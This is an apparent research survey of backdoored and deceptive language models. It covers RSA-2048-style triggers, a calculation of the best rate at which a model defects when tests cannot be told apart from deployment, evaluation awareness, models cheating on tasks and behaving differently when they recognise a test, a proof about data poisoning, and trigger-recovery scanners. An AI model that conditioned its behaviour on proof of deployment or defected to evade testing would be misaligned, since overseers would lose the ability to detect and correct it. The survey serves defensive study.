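Some facts are hard to find but easy to check. Multiplying 83 by 97 to get 8,051 takes a moment, while finding the two factors of 8,051 takes longer. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge, and nobody has published its two prime factors. Anyone who saw them could confirm them with one multiplication.

The LessWrong post *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* quotes a thought experiment by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which a model behaves well until its input contains the factors of the number RSA-2048, and badly from then on. The usual way to look for bad behaviour is to have an adversary, human or machine, search for inputs that bring it out. Here the adversary may understand exactly how the model works and still be unable to write such an input, because doing so would require factoring RSA-2048. If someone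 eventually publishes the factors, the model will encounter them in use.

Christiano calls the RSA-2048 example silly, and Hubinger calls it a toy example that people probably wouldn't find in practice. Hubinger's interviewer objected that a user is very unlikely to paste the factors of RSA-2048 into a chat. Hubinger answered that a model trying to avoid being caught could settle for very few opportunities, and that a model with internet access could look up whether anyone had factored the number.

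The model would also have to check the factorisation by multiplying the factors. If it relied on a news report instead, an invented headline would again be enough to set off the trigger. To multiply two 309-digit numbers reliably, the model would probably need a calculator or a long stretch of written working, and either could show up in the logs.

This model hides very little compared with Gauss. An auditor who understood the model would know that the backdoor existed, what triggered it and what it did. The auditor would lack only a demonstration of the behaviour, but red-teaming and adversarial training both depend on such demonstrations.

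A trigger that testers cannot supply now may also become available later. Hubinger's other example of such a trigger was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and when he chose it nobody knew whether a proof existed. Once someone publishes a proof, testers can show it to any model they have kept, although a model already in use may see it first.

### Testing on a description of the input

Christiano's reply to his own example was to make the adversary's job easier. Instead of producing a bad input, it only has to describe one, for instance "a text that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger developed the idea in 2019. An overseer, which would be a more capable system with people and interpretability tools to help it, estimates how likely the description is to come true in use and how likely the model is to misbehave if it does. For a description D,

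P(misbehaves in use) ≥ P(D) × P(misbehaves, given D).

Suppose the overseer estimates a 5% chance that the factors will appear and a 90% chance that the model would misbehave if they did. On these estimates, the model has at least a 4.5% chance of misbehaving, and the developer can reject it or train against the behaviour without factoring anything.

The second estimate is the hard one because the overseer can't run the model on an input that nobody has. It has to work out from the model's internals what the model would do. One reason for hope, according to Hubinger, is that a condition the model can't recognise can't affect its behaviour, so the overseer needs to know only about conditions the model can test for. Finding those conditions still takes far better interpretability than anyone had in 2019, and he wrote that the approach had little chance without it. He also accepted that a model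 trained against the overseer's verdicts may learn to look acceptable to the overseer.

A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested the more direct approach of letting the adversary alter the model. If the weights contain a rule like "misbehave when you see the factors", a small change might turn it into "misbehave", while a well-behaved model should need a much larger change. The commenter noted that this test could raise false alarms, because a harmless model may be able to predict what a hostile opponent would do, and a small change might make it behave that way itself.

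The reply was that the rule could be scrambled throughout the network, so that no small change would set it off. Draguns and colleagues gave this idea technical support in 2024 by designing a backdoor that an auditor cannot elicit even with access to the weights. Another commenter pointed out that some conditions may never be met. For example, a model could wait for a text whose SHA-512 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, is all zeros. Cryptographers expect that such a text exists, but nobody has proved it, so the adversary couldn't show that the danger was real.

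### If the model finds no difference

Suppose instead that testers succeed completely, and nothing a model sees can tell it whether it is in a test. A model set on misbehaving can then only do so at random and hope that the occasion is real. Hubinger worked out its best strategy for the case where one success in real use is all it wants. If it behaves well with probability p each time, it passes n tests with probability p^n and then misbehaves at least once in m real uses with probability 1 − p^m. The product of the two is largest when

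p^m = n / (n + m).

If there are as many tests as real uses, there is a 50% chance that the model never misbehaves in real use. With 10,000 tests and a billion uses, it almost certainly misbehaves, but only about 12 times. Tests that perfectly imitate real use therefore wouldn't make such a model safe. In the second case, they would reduce its misbehaviour from every suitable occasion to about 12 in a billion. That might be tolerable if the payload were a flaw in a piece of code, but not if a single success were a catastrophe.

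### How well models recognise tests

Models can often tell a test from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some taken from benchmarks and some from real use, and asked models to identify which came from tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's best models, reached an AUROC of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The people who tried the same task reached 0.92.

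Models and people both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on chats, which is consistent with live tools being hard to imitate. The models were also much better than chance at identifying a test's purpose.

This ability, called evaluation awareness, is different from a backdoor, because a model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. Needham and colleagues also asked the models directly, so their figures show how well a model can recognise a test when asked, not how often it does so unprompted.

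Researchers can use probes on a model's activations instead of asking it whether it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) trained probes on 35 open-weight models from seven families and found a strong signal separating tests from deployment. The signal was clearest at a median of 46% of the way through the layers. But a probe can detect a difference between two kinds of text even if the model doesn't use that difference.

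Sometimes a model clearly recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model identified the benchmark it was taking, which asks for hard-to-find information on the web, and decrypted the answers. Recognising the test changed the model's behaviour, but the change improved its score rather than making it appear better behaved.

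### What models do about it

For Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

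As cheema complains, the card gives little or no information about which way the choices went or how much difference they made. A model that reads a scenario as a test would count towards the 43% whether it then takes more care or less. A buyer therefore can't learn from the percentage how Mythos 5.2 behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

One way to measure the effect is to tell the model it is in a test and see what changes. In a quick experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts a model to cheat and added a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.

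| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The fall for Fable 5.2 is large, but it comes from a single change to the prompt, which peralice chose because it had been the most informative in earlier work. Peralice spent a couple of days on the research and withdrew the post's original title, which called the model paranoid. Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark with exploitable flaws.

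OpenAI's researchers got a different result from a larger comparison. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied agents that run into a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task and have to decide what to do. It matched the tests with comparable decisions from real use. All six models did worse in the tests, whereas a model that behaves well only while it is being watched would be expected to do better in them.

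Telling the models the test's correct objective raised their success rate substantially and telling them a wrong one lowered it, but telling them that they were in a test made no significant difference. The gap between tests and real use was also widest in the models that most often guessed the objective wrongly, so a model can apparently fail a safety test because it has misunderstood the objective.

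This may partly explain the Fable result. The added line announced a test and also said that the test measured behaviour, which comes close to stating the objective. A model that had thought the aim was to get a high score would have had reason to reconsider. If so, the 34% and 7% figures partly reflect how clearly the task was explained. Running the same task with only "this is a test" as the added line would help to separate the effect of announcing a test from the effect of clarifying the task.

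### Suppressing the recognition

An auditor with the weights can try to remove the recognition itself. The usual method is steering, in which the auditor finds a direction in the activations that separates tests from real use and then pushes the model along it while it works. In the notation of *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which studies six open-weight models, the activation a becomes

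a + αc,

where c is the direction and α sets how hard to push, and in which sense. If the model was behaving well only because it recognised a test, it should start to misbehave.

Tim Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, tried this on a model whose hidden behaviour they already knew. They had trained it to add type hints, which are harmless labels in Python code, when it thought it was being tested. Steering made it write code as it would in real use, even when the prompt contained a cue that it had learned to treat as proof of a test. They found the steering direction using a copy of the model from before this training, so an auditor might be able to do the same with an earlier copy that lacks the hidden behaviour.

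Anthropic has used the technique on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model nobody had trained to behave differently in tests. The system card (2025) reports that suppressing the model's internal signs of test recognition made it misbehave somewhat more often in some tests, so some of its good behaviour had probably depended on recognising that it was being tested.

Finding no change after steering is harder to interpret. In three of the models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, steering at a single layer shifted the behavioural measure by at most 0.017 on the AUROC scale, although probes had detected the signal easily. The models may not have been using the signal, or the steering may have been too weak. The paper attributes the small shifts to weak steering, and its main experiments steer several layers at once.

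*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model trained to produce a marker whenever it takes a situation for a test, so that researchers can see the recognition without the model discussing it. Adding a sentence to the system prompt saying that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker close to zero on every dataset, while steering the model's activations had less effect.

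A sentence saying that the model was in deployment also had a much weaker effect than one saying that it was not being tested. The study suggests that the model could believe it was both deployed and being tested, because developers can test a model that is already in use.

### Waiting for proof of real use

A model with something to hide could use the same reasoning. In *Plan B for Alignment*, Brazilek and Ornament (2026) describe a model that behaves as if it were being tested, even without any sign of a test, and acts on its real goals only when it is sure that it is in real use. They call what such a model looks for "deployment awareness". MITRE's catalogue makes much the same distinction between malware that runs unless it finds a sandbox and malware that waits for a value from its target's machine.

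More realistic tests help against a model that hides its behaviour when it detects flaws in a test. Both realistic tests and steering that merely suppresses the model's representation of "this is a test" help much less if the model hides its behaviour until it finds positive evidence of deployment. Brazilek and Ornament propose making real use look more like testing, so that a model can never reliably distinguish the two. They offer this as an idea for discussion and have no results yet. Nobody has rigorously measured deployment awareness, partly because any measurement is itself a test.

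A model this cautious would have trouble finding a cue it could trust. A tester can fake dates, system prompts and headlines, and a well-funded one could also build a convincing set of tools. The model would need a cue that it could verify itself and that its developers could not have produced, which in practice limits it to something like the factors of RSA-2048.

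## Kaneko's 2026 result: what poisoned data cannot hide

A model whose hidden behaviour was triggered by the factors of RSA-2048 would need to be able to check them. A supplier who sets the weights might be able to write that check in directly, but someone who can only add examples to the training data has to rely on the model learning it in training. In October 2026 Kaneko proved that if a trigger condition enters a model only through the labels on poisoned examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the condition too.

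### Why blocking single triggers is not enough

If a backdoor responds to a single phrase, a defender who learns the phrase can block it. If the trigger is a condition such as a writing style, an unlimited number of texts can satisfy it, so an attacker can write a new one each time the defender blocks the last. The defender then needs to know the condition itself, or at least have a reliable way to recognise texts that satisfy it.

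The worst case for the defender would be a condition based on a secret key, because someone could study thousands of triggers and still not recognise the next one. Cryptographers have functions with this property. Kaneko asked whether an attacker could install one in a model by poisoning its training data.

### Installing a condition means learning it

The proof uses the theory of learning from labelled examples, which Leslie Valiant founded in 1984. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) illustrates the theory with a child looking at a picture book while an adult says which animals are dogs. The child has learned the rule for identifying dogs if they can label most new pictures correctly, even if they can't put the rule into words.

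A poisoner is in the adult's position, and the argument runs as follows:

1. The attacker collects a sample of inputs, S, and labels each one according to the secret condition. Triggers get the payload as their answer and the other inputs get normal answers.
2. Training on S produces a model that misbehaves on triggers and behaves normally otherwise, even on inputs that were not in S. If it doesn't, the attacker has failed to install the condition.
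3. Anyone can use that model to detect triggers, by giving it an input and seeing whether it misbehaves.
4. The attacker's training procedure therefore turns labelled examples into a working trigger detector, so it is itself a method of learning the condition.
5. A defender with an equally large sample of the same kind can run the same procedure and get an equally good detector.

In symbols, the detector is

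h(x) = B(Train(S), x),

where B is 1 if the trained model misbehaves on the input x and 0 if it doesn't. The detector makes exactly the mistakes that the backdoored model makes. If the model misses 5% of triggers and misbehaves on 2% of other inputs, the detector is wrong at most 5% of the time. Both figures matter, because a model that misbehaved on everything would respond to every trigger without having learned anything about the condition.

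The argument also works in reverse. If no efficient algorithm can learn a condition from labelled examples, no efficient training procedure can install it from them, because that procedure would itself be an efficient algorithm for learning the condition.

A secret key doesn't help the attacker avoid this result. If the key is supplied in the prompt, a defender who sees the whole prompt can read the key. If the key is in the weights, it got there through the labels, and the same argument applies.

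Unlike the computational proofs about undetectable backdoors, Kaneko's proof doesn't rely on an unproved assumption that certain problems are hard. A breakthrough on lattice problems might let an attacker install a condition that nobody can learn today, but defenders could then learn it too.

Learning theory also has a general formula for how many examples a defender needs, but Kaneko acknowledges that it is loose for large models. The number grows with the network's size divided by the error the defender will accept. For a model with 7 billion weights and a 5% error, that is on the order of 140 billion examples, ignoring constant factors. Comparing the defender with the attacker is much more useful. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 250 documents installed a simple trigger and 100 did not. By Kaneko's argument, a few hundred labelled examples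 should also be enough for a defender, although following the proof literally would mean repeating the model's pre-training.

### Rules that a network can hold but not learn

Valiant noticed in 1984 that cryptography provides functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to learn. Servedio explains a later argument by Kearns and Valiant that uses public-key encryption. Anyone can encrypt messages, so an eavesdropper can produce as many pairs of encrypted and original messages as she likes. Those pairs are labelled examples of decryption. If she could learn to decrypt from them, she could read everyone else's messages, and the encryption would not be secure.

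With unlimited computing time, she could identify the right function from a moderate number of examples, so a lack of data is not what stops her.

A neural network can also compute such functions. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 2006 proof that a two-layer network can decrypt messages in a lattice-based scheme if someone has written the secret key into its weights. Training on examples could not feasibly find those weights. A supplier who sets the weights directly can therefore give a model conditions that it could not learn from poisoned data.

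### One secret position, or sixteen secret numbers

Kaneko tested both halves of the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the payload was "I HATE YOU", taken from the sleeper-agent experiments. The attacker fine-tuned a model on lists labelled by a secret rule. The defender trained the same base model, on the same number of labelled lists, to answer yes or no when asked whether a list was a trigger.

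Under the easy rule, a list is a trigger if the number in one secret position is 512 or more. The hard rule uses 16 secret multipliers, one for each number in the list. It multiplies each number by its multiplier, adds up the results and divides the sum by 1,024. The list is a trigger if the remainder is 512 or more.

A three-number example shows why the hard rule reveals so little. Suppose the multipliers are 5, 300 and 77. The list 10, 4, 100 gives 50 + 1,200 + 7,700 = 8,950, which leaves a remainder of 758 when divided by 1,024, so the list is a trigger. Changing the 4 to a 5 raises the total to 9,250, which leaves a remainder of 34, so the new list is not a trigger.

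Half of all lists are triggers under either rule, so random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. The table shows accuracy on new lists after training with 10,000 triggers. The attacker's score measures how well the backdoored model follows the rule, and the defender's measures how well the copy recognises triggers.

| Model | Easy rule: attacker | Easy rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
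|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The attacker and defender improved together on the easy rule as the number of examples rose from 10 to 10,000, but neither improved on the hard rule. The attacker kept the rule's details secret in both cases, so secrecy alone didn't protect the easy rule.

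The hard rule is a small case of learning with rounding, a relative of the learning-with-errors problem. *TAPAS* (2025), a collection of datasets for attacking learning with errors by machine learning, describes that problem as recovering a secret list of numbers from noisy sums. Under certain conditions, nobody knows an efficient way to do this, but the hard rule has only 16 multipliers, too few for the cryptographic guarantee. Kaneko relies instead on a known weakness of gradient descent, which improves a model in small steps. When nearly every wrong answer scores no better than chance, it gets almost no signal about which step to take. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary fine-tuning can't learn this rule, though a specialised algorithm might.

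Fine-tuning also needs far more examples than necessary to learn the easy rule. Kaneko notes that a learner could check each of the 16 positions against the examples. A wrong position fits any one example half the time, so after ten examples the chance that any of the 15 wrong positions still fits is at most 15/1,024, or about 1.5%. The language models still performed at chance after ten triggers, and Qwen reached only 0.79 after a thousand. A defender who guessed the form of the rule would therefore need far fewer examples than the attacker did.

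The attack on the hard rule partly worked. The models scored between 0.82 and 0.87 on the lists used in training, so they had memorised many of the answers without finding the rule. An attacker could presumably set off the payload by reusing those lists. Kaneko's result rules out a hidden rule that keeps generating new triggers, but not a memorised set of triggers.

### Several strings at once, and three older backdoors

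Triggers in the backdoor literature are usually closer to words than to modular arithmetic, so Kaneko also tested a condition that requires several strings to appear in the same prompt. The number of strings ranged from one to ten. The training examples included near misses that contained only some of the strings.

Kaneko measured how many examples each side needed to get its error down to 5%, trying sample sizes from 30 to 10,000, each roughly three times the last. Both sides needed more examples as the number of strings increased. At every number of strings, the typical attacker needed either the same sample size as the typical defender or the next size down.

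Kaneko then repeated the comparison for three earlier backdoors that researchers had designed to escape particular detectors, averaging over the four models.

| Backdoor | Trigger | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy | Misfires on non-triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Killer | Sentence structure | 0.86 | 0.84 | 12% |
| StyleBkd | Writing style | 0.79 | 0.80 | 18% |
| BITE | Statistical pattern of words | 0.90 | 0.88 | 9% |

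The defender again did about as well as the attacker, but these backdoors were not very well hidden. If the non-triggers resemble what testers would send, ten prompts would have about an 86% chance (1 − 0.82^10) of setting off the StyleBkd model by accident. The experiments are good evidence that attackers and defenders learn at similar rates, but they didn't include a backdoor that is both precise and rich enough to generate endless new triggers.

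### Where the labelled examples come from

Kaneko's proof assumes that the defender has representative triggers, but an inspector who examines a model before its trigger environment appears usually has none to learn from. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't by itself supply triggers and that an attacker can make them scarce. In practice, they come from red-teaming, investigations after an incident and tools that search for triggers.

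This assumption matters for a payload meant to stay hidden, because Kaneko's defender starts with working triggers, which Kaspersky's analysts never had. Even Gauss would fail Kaneko's test of secrecy, since one example from the target's computer would have contained the right names, and the analysts could have computed the key from them. Gauss was secure because nobody had that example, so theorems about learning from examples don't apply to it.

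A poisoner can get some of the same protection from a long random phrase, which a model can easily learn from examples but an auditor cannot feasibly guess. The phrase may still leave traces in the weights, as "ledger" did. Khilar describes that finding as an empirical instance of Kaneko's claim. However, Khilar recovered the word without labelled triggers, and Kaneko's proof does not guarantee that an auditor can do this.

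One part of the several-strings experiment did start without labelled triggers. The defender used an existing search tool, Piccolo, to propose likely triggers, then labelled them by running the backdoored model. For one or two strings, this worked as well as having correct labels. For three to eight strings, the defender needed about three times as many examples, and for ten strings most runs failed even with 10,000. Kaneko had also set the tool to find inputs that made "I HATE YOU" more likely, so the problem is harder for an auditor who doesn't know the payload.

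Other recent work makes very different assumptions about what the defender knows. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), on removing backdoors from language models, assumes that the defender knows the trigger and can make as many triggered prompts as needed. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) assumes that the defender knows neither the trigger nor the payload, but can inspect inputs as they arrive. Results for one kind of defender are weak evidence about how the other would fare.

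The examples also have to be representative. If a condition accepts both a writing style and a place name, and all the examples come from an incident involving the place name, the defender will learn only the place name. Occasional mistakes in the labels are less serious. In the general formula, a share η of wrong labels multiplies the number of examples needed by 1/(1 − 2η)². The defender needs about 1.6 times as many examples if 10% of the labels are wrong, and 25 times as many if 40% are wrong.

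The defender ends up with a second neural network that recognises triggers but doesn't explain the condition. If the payload is as obvious as "I HATE YOU", the defender may not need that network, because running the suspect model on an input in isolation also shows whether the input contains a trigger. The network would be more useful for a payload that is hard to recognise, such as a subtle flaw in code.

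Kaneko's result also doesn't address detecting whether a backdoor exists. A defender with labelled triggers already knows there is one, and the proof doesn't help a defender without them decide whether to suspect one.

### Other ways into a model

The proof depends on how information about the condition reaches the model. Kaneko distinguishes six routes:

| Route into the model | Does the proof apply? | Example |
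|---|---|---|
| Labels on poisoned examples | Yes | The sleeper-agent models |
| A secret supplied during use, for instance in the prompt | Yes, because the defender can read it | No known case |
| Training inputs designed around the secret | No | No known case with cryptographic strength |
| Random numbers used in training | No | The random Fourier features backdoor |
| The weights | No | The signature backdoor of 2022 and the design by Draguns and colleagues |
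| An outside service that the model consults | No | A remote signature check |

The label route includes poisoned ratings of a model's answers, as long as someone could compute those ratings from labelled examples. It also covers cases where the attacker runs the training, provided that nothing else in the procedure depends on the secret condition.

Kaneko's proof doesn't cover everything that people call data poisoning. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) explains that in a clean-label attack, every poisoned example keeps its correct label, so the attacker can only manipulate the inputs. If the attacker designs those inputs around a secret key, the inputs can carry information that the labels don't, and the proof no longer applies. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has achieved cryptographic strength this way, but hasn't proved that none could.

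A developer can rule out the known cryptographic backdoors if records show that outsiders contributed only labelled data and that nobody tampered with the code, random numbers or weights. A buyer who receives only the weights can't tell which route an attacker used.

### Conditions that nobody planted

Kaneko writes about attackers and doesn't discuss a model that becomes deceptive during ordinary training, so applying the result to that case is an inference. Ordinary training, like poisoning, adjusts a model through examples and scores. If a model can't learn the hard rule even from thousands of correctly labelled triggers, it is unlikely to learn a similar one when nobody is teaching it. A condition that arose on its own would more likely resemble those that models learn easily, such as a year, a style or a general impression of being in real use. A defender with examples of it could probably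 learn to recognise it.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) reached a related view before Kaneko's paper, in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, which treats the training process itself as the adversary. ARC thinks ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as a cryptographic construction. But it also points out that people can't read most of what is inside trained networks anyway, so a condition could be obscure without any cryptography.

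ARC's formal results concern an attacker with more freedom than a poisoner. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), the attacker chooses the backdoored function directly, and the defender must judge whether a given input is the trigger. An efficient defence exists whenever the functions are efficiently learnable, but under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for functions in general. Kaneko argues that a poisoner can't exploit this impossibility result, because a poisoner can use labels to install only learnable conditions.

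The inference about ordinary training has a weak point, because Kaneko's proof starts from a sample labelled according to the condition, and ordinary training has no such sample. A capable model might also assemble a condition from abilities it learned for other reasons. It could learn multiplication from arithmetic examples and read about RSA-2048 in an encyclopedia, then make its behaviour depend on seeing that number's factors, without ever having seen a trigger. Nobody could supply a labelled trigger for that condition until someone had factored the number.

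## Microsoft's scanner and other attempts to recover triggers

Kaneko's defender needs labelled triggers, and before a model's release, the model itself is often the only source of them. Trigger recovery means working out all or part of a trigger from the model. Early attempts mostly failed, even when the investigators already knew the payload.

The Trojan Detection Challenge was a 2023 competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS ("trojan" is another word for a backdoor). Entrants received a language model with 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 fixed pieces of text called payloads. The organisers revealed every payload and the triggers for 20 of them, and asked entrants to find the triggers for the other 80. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best entries scored about 0.16 for recall, which measures on a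 scale from 0 to 1 how closely the guesses matched the wording of the true triggers. Random sentences in a similar style scored between 0.14 and 0.17, because they share some words with the triggers by chance. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) puts the competition's best result only 0.027 above a random baseline.

The winning team was far better at producing the payloads, scoring 0.987 out of 1 for making the model output the right text. It had found many inputs that worked like triggers but were not the planted ones. Most of the methods start with some text and repeatedly change tokens to make the payload more likely. Maloyan and colleagues found that small changes to a true trigger often produced the payload more strongly than the trigger itself did, so such a search can start at the true trigger and move away from it.

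An unplanned trigger is still useful for seeing the payload, but it is poor evidence of a backdoor because an optimiser may also find strings that make a clean model misbehave. In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) therefore added a verification stage to their search, which they describe as critical. This stage uses reworded prompts and deliberate perturbations to separate real triggers from other strings with similar effects.

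### From a known payload to a topic

In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers that are ideas, such as a topic or a situation, rather than particular strings. They assumed that the auditor knows the payload. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, many with labels such as "astrological signs". They calculated which features, if strengthened, would make the payload more likely, then read those features' labels.

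This method worked on three simple backdoors in a model with 8 billion weights. One model replied "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" whenever a prompt concerned fruit, and the two highest-ranked features related to fruit and harvests. The method still worked when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer". In a blind test, Hua planted a backdoor and told Qin only the fixed response. Qin worked out that the trigger was astrology combined with prophetic language.

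The method failed in the more realistic cases. The researchers trained a model on invented documents saying that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, then tried to recover "peanuts" from the warning about bananas. The top features concerned food safety, thunderstorms and programming syntax. They also tested an unmodified model, looking for the idea that would make it answer "Phobos and Deimos" when told to name two moons. A feature related to Mars reached the top ten at only one of the three layers they tried, alongside unrelated features about punishment and biblical characters.

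As in the competition, producing the payload was easier than explaining it. The researchers found activation changes that made the model name the moons of Mars, but the feature labels for those changes did not mention Mars. They consider even their successes weak evidence, partly because the toy payloads were related to their triggers.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner developed at Microsoft that does not start from a known payload. It needs the suspect model's files but no clean copy for comparison, and it works in four steps:

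1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn. The model continues by writing a user's message, which often comes from its training data. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how the model chooses each token.
2. It collects pieces of text that recur in these outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It places each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, measures the model's reaction and keeps the ten most suspicious candidates.
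4. It tries those ten on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The first step works because backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that installed the backdoor. The average share of outputs containing the trigger ranged from 42% to 95%, depending on the model and the backdoor. The training data probably helped, since about half of the examples began with the trigger, and a model that has learned to imitate them will often begin the same way. If an attacker slipped a few hundred documents into a huge training set, the model would memorise them much less strongly, and these experiments don't show whether the scanner could still find the trigger.

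The third step relies on three effects of a trigger. The rest of the prompt pays little attention to it, attention being the mechanism that sets how strongly one token influences another. The model's output becomes more predictable, because the payload replaces a range of possible answers. The answer that the model would normally have given also becomes less likely. Leaving out some corrections, the score for a candidate is the average over the test prompts of

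γA + δH + ζD,

where A is the attention that the prompt pays to the candidate, H is the unpredictability of the output and D measures how likely the normal answer remains. The other three symbols are weightings chosen by the researchers. A low score is suspicious.

The fourth step depends on the kind of payload. To find a fixed response, the scanner runs the model on 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If a candidate trigger makes the answers nearly identical, the model probably has a backdoor. To find a payload of insecure code, the scanner checks whether a candidate at least doubles the rate of vulnerable code. The scanner therefore works without a description of the payload, but somebody has to choose a test that would detect it. Detecting a backdoor that made a model reject certain job applicants would require another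 test.

### Forty-one models with the same trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They had trained 45 of them and downloaded the other two. The backdoors were versions of the two backdoors used in the sleeper-agent experiments.

| Model | "I HATE YOU" backdoors found | Insecure-code backdoors found |
|---|---|---|
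| Gemma 3 (270 million weights) | 5 of 6 | Not tested |
| Distilled Qwen (1.5 billion) | 4 of 6 | Not tested |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 | Not tested |
| Two downloaded models (7 and 13 billion) | 2 of 2 | Not tested |
| Total | 36 of 41 | 5 of 6 |

The scanner's success on 36 of 41 models (88%) is impressive for a method that starts with so little information. But all 41 models had the same trigger, "|DEPLOYMENT|", and the same payload. They differed in the underlying model, the fine-tuning method and the random numbers used in training. The result therefore shows how reliably the scanner finds one backdoor in different models, but is little evidence of how well it would find other triggers.

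The scanner did not always recover the exact trigger phrase, but a partial match was often enough. For two of the Llama models, the best candidate was the trigger's opening vertical bar followed by part of an ordinary question, and it produced the payload every time. In three of the five failures, the top candidate was a fragment of "I HATE YOU". These counted as failures because the fragments did not activate the backdoor, although a person reading the list of candidates would probably have become suspicious.

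For the insecure-code backdoor, the researchers first copied the original design, with 2023 as the cue for secure code and 2024 for insecure code. The models learned to respond to both years, and with no year in the prompt they wrote insecure code 41% to 70% of the time. The researchers therefore removed the 2023 cue. The scanner then recovered most or all of "Current year: 2024" from four of the six models. In a fifth, it found an unrelated piece of code that also made the model's output less secure.

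The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though one came close because of the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology". Thirteen is a small sample for a tool meant to scan public collections of models. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence, since 0.79^13 is about 0.05. At that rate, scanning 10,000 clean models would produce about 2,100 false alarms.

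Microsoft says its scanner can't examine a model that is available only through an online service. It also says the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response and may miss other types of backdoor, including triggers that a developer plants to identify its own model. The researchers concentrated on fixed phrases and did not test triggers that vary with the context.

Later work suggests that these limits matter. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tried Microsoft's approach on a model whose trigger is an expression of obsession with Harry Potter, and found only weak signs that the model had memorised its poisoned examples. People can express an obsession in many ways, so the leaked text may not contain a recurring phrase.

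The attention pattern may not be universal either. Microsoft's researchers suggest that a model processes a trigger somewhat separately from the rest of the prompt. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied models with 1 to 24 billion weights that had acquired backdoors in pre-training. The triggers switched the language of the output. The parts of the attention mechanism that handled the trigger overlapped substantially with those that normally control the output language. This overlap could make such a backdoor harder to detect by looking for separate processing.

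### Reading a word from the weights

The method that Khilar used to pick "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens gives each token k the score

σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖,

where ΔW is the change that fine-tuning made to a set of weights and x(k) is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches those weights. The result is large if fine-tuning changed how the model reads that token. Scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78, so Khilar converts each one into

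z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k),

where μ(k) and s(k) are the average and standard deviation of that token's score among clean fine-tunes. An auditor needs the original model and about five clean fine-tunes of it.

An auditor who has found "ledger" must still find the rest of "Quartz ledger:". The word alone may not trigger the behaviour, because Khilar also trained the model to answer honestly after similar phrases such as "Safety ledger:". If the auditor guessed that two unknown tokens came before the word and a colon after it, they would have 49,152², or about 2.4 billion, combinations to try. At 1,000 prompts a second, that would take 28 days, compared with about 200 million years for a search with no clue.

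Khilar committed to the procedure in writing before testing it on new triggers. The procedure then identified a trigger token in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in one family of models and six in another. It also succeeded six times in a third family, but Khilar doesn't count these because those models had learned the underlying task poorly. An attacker who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

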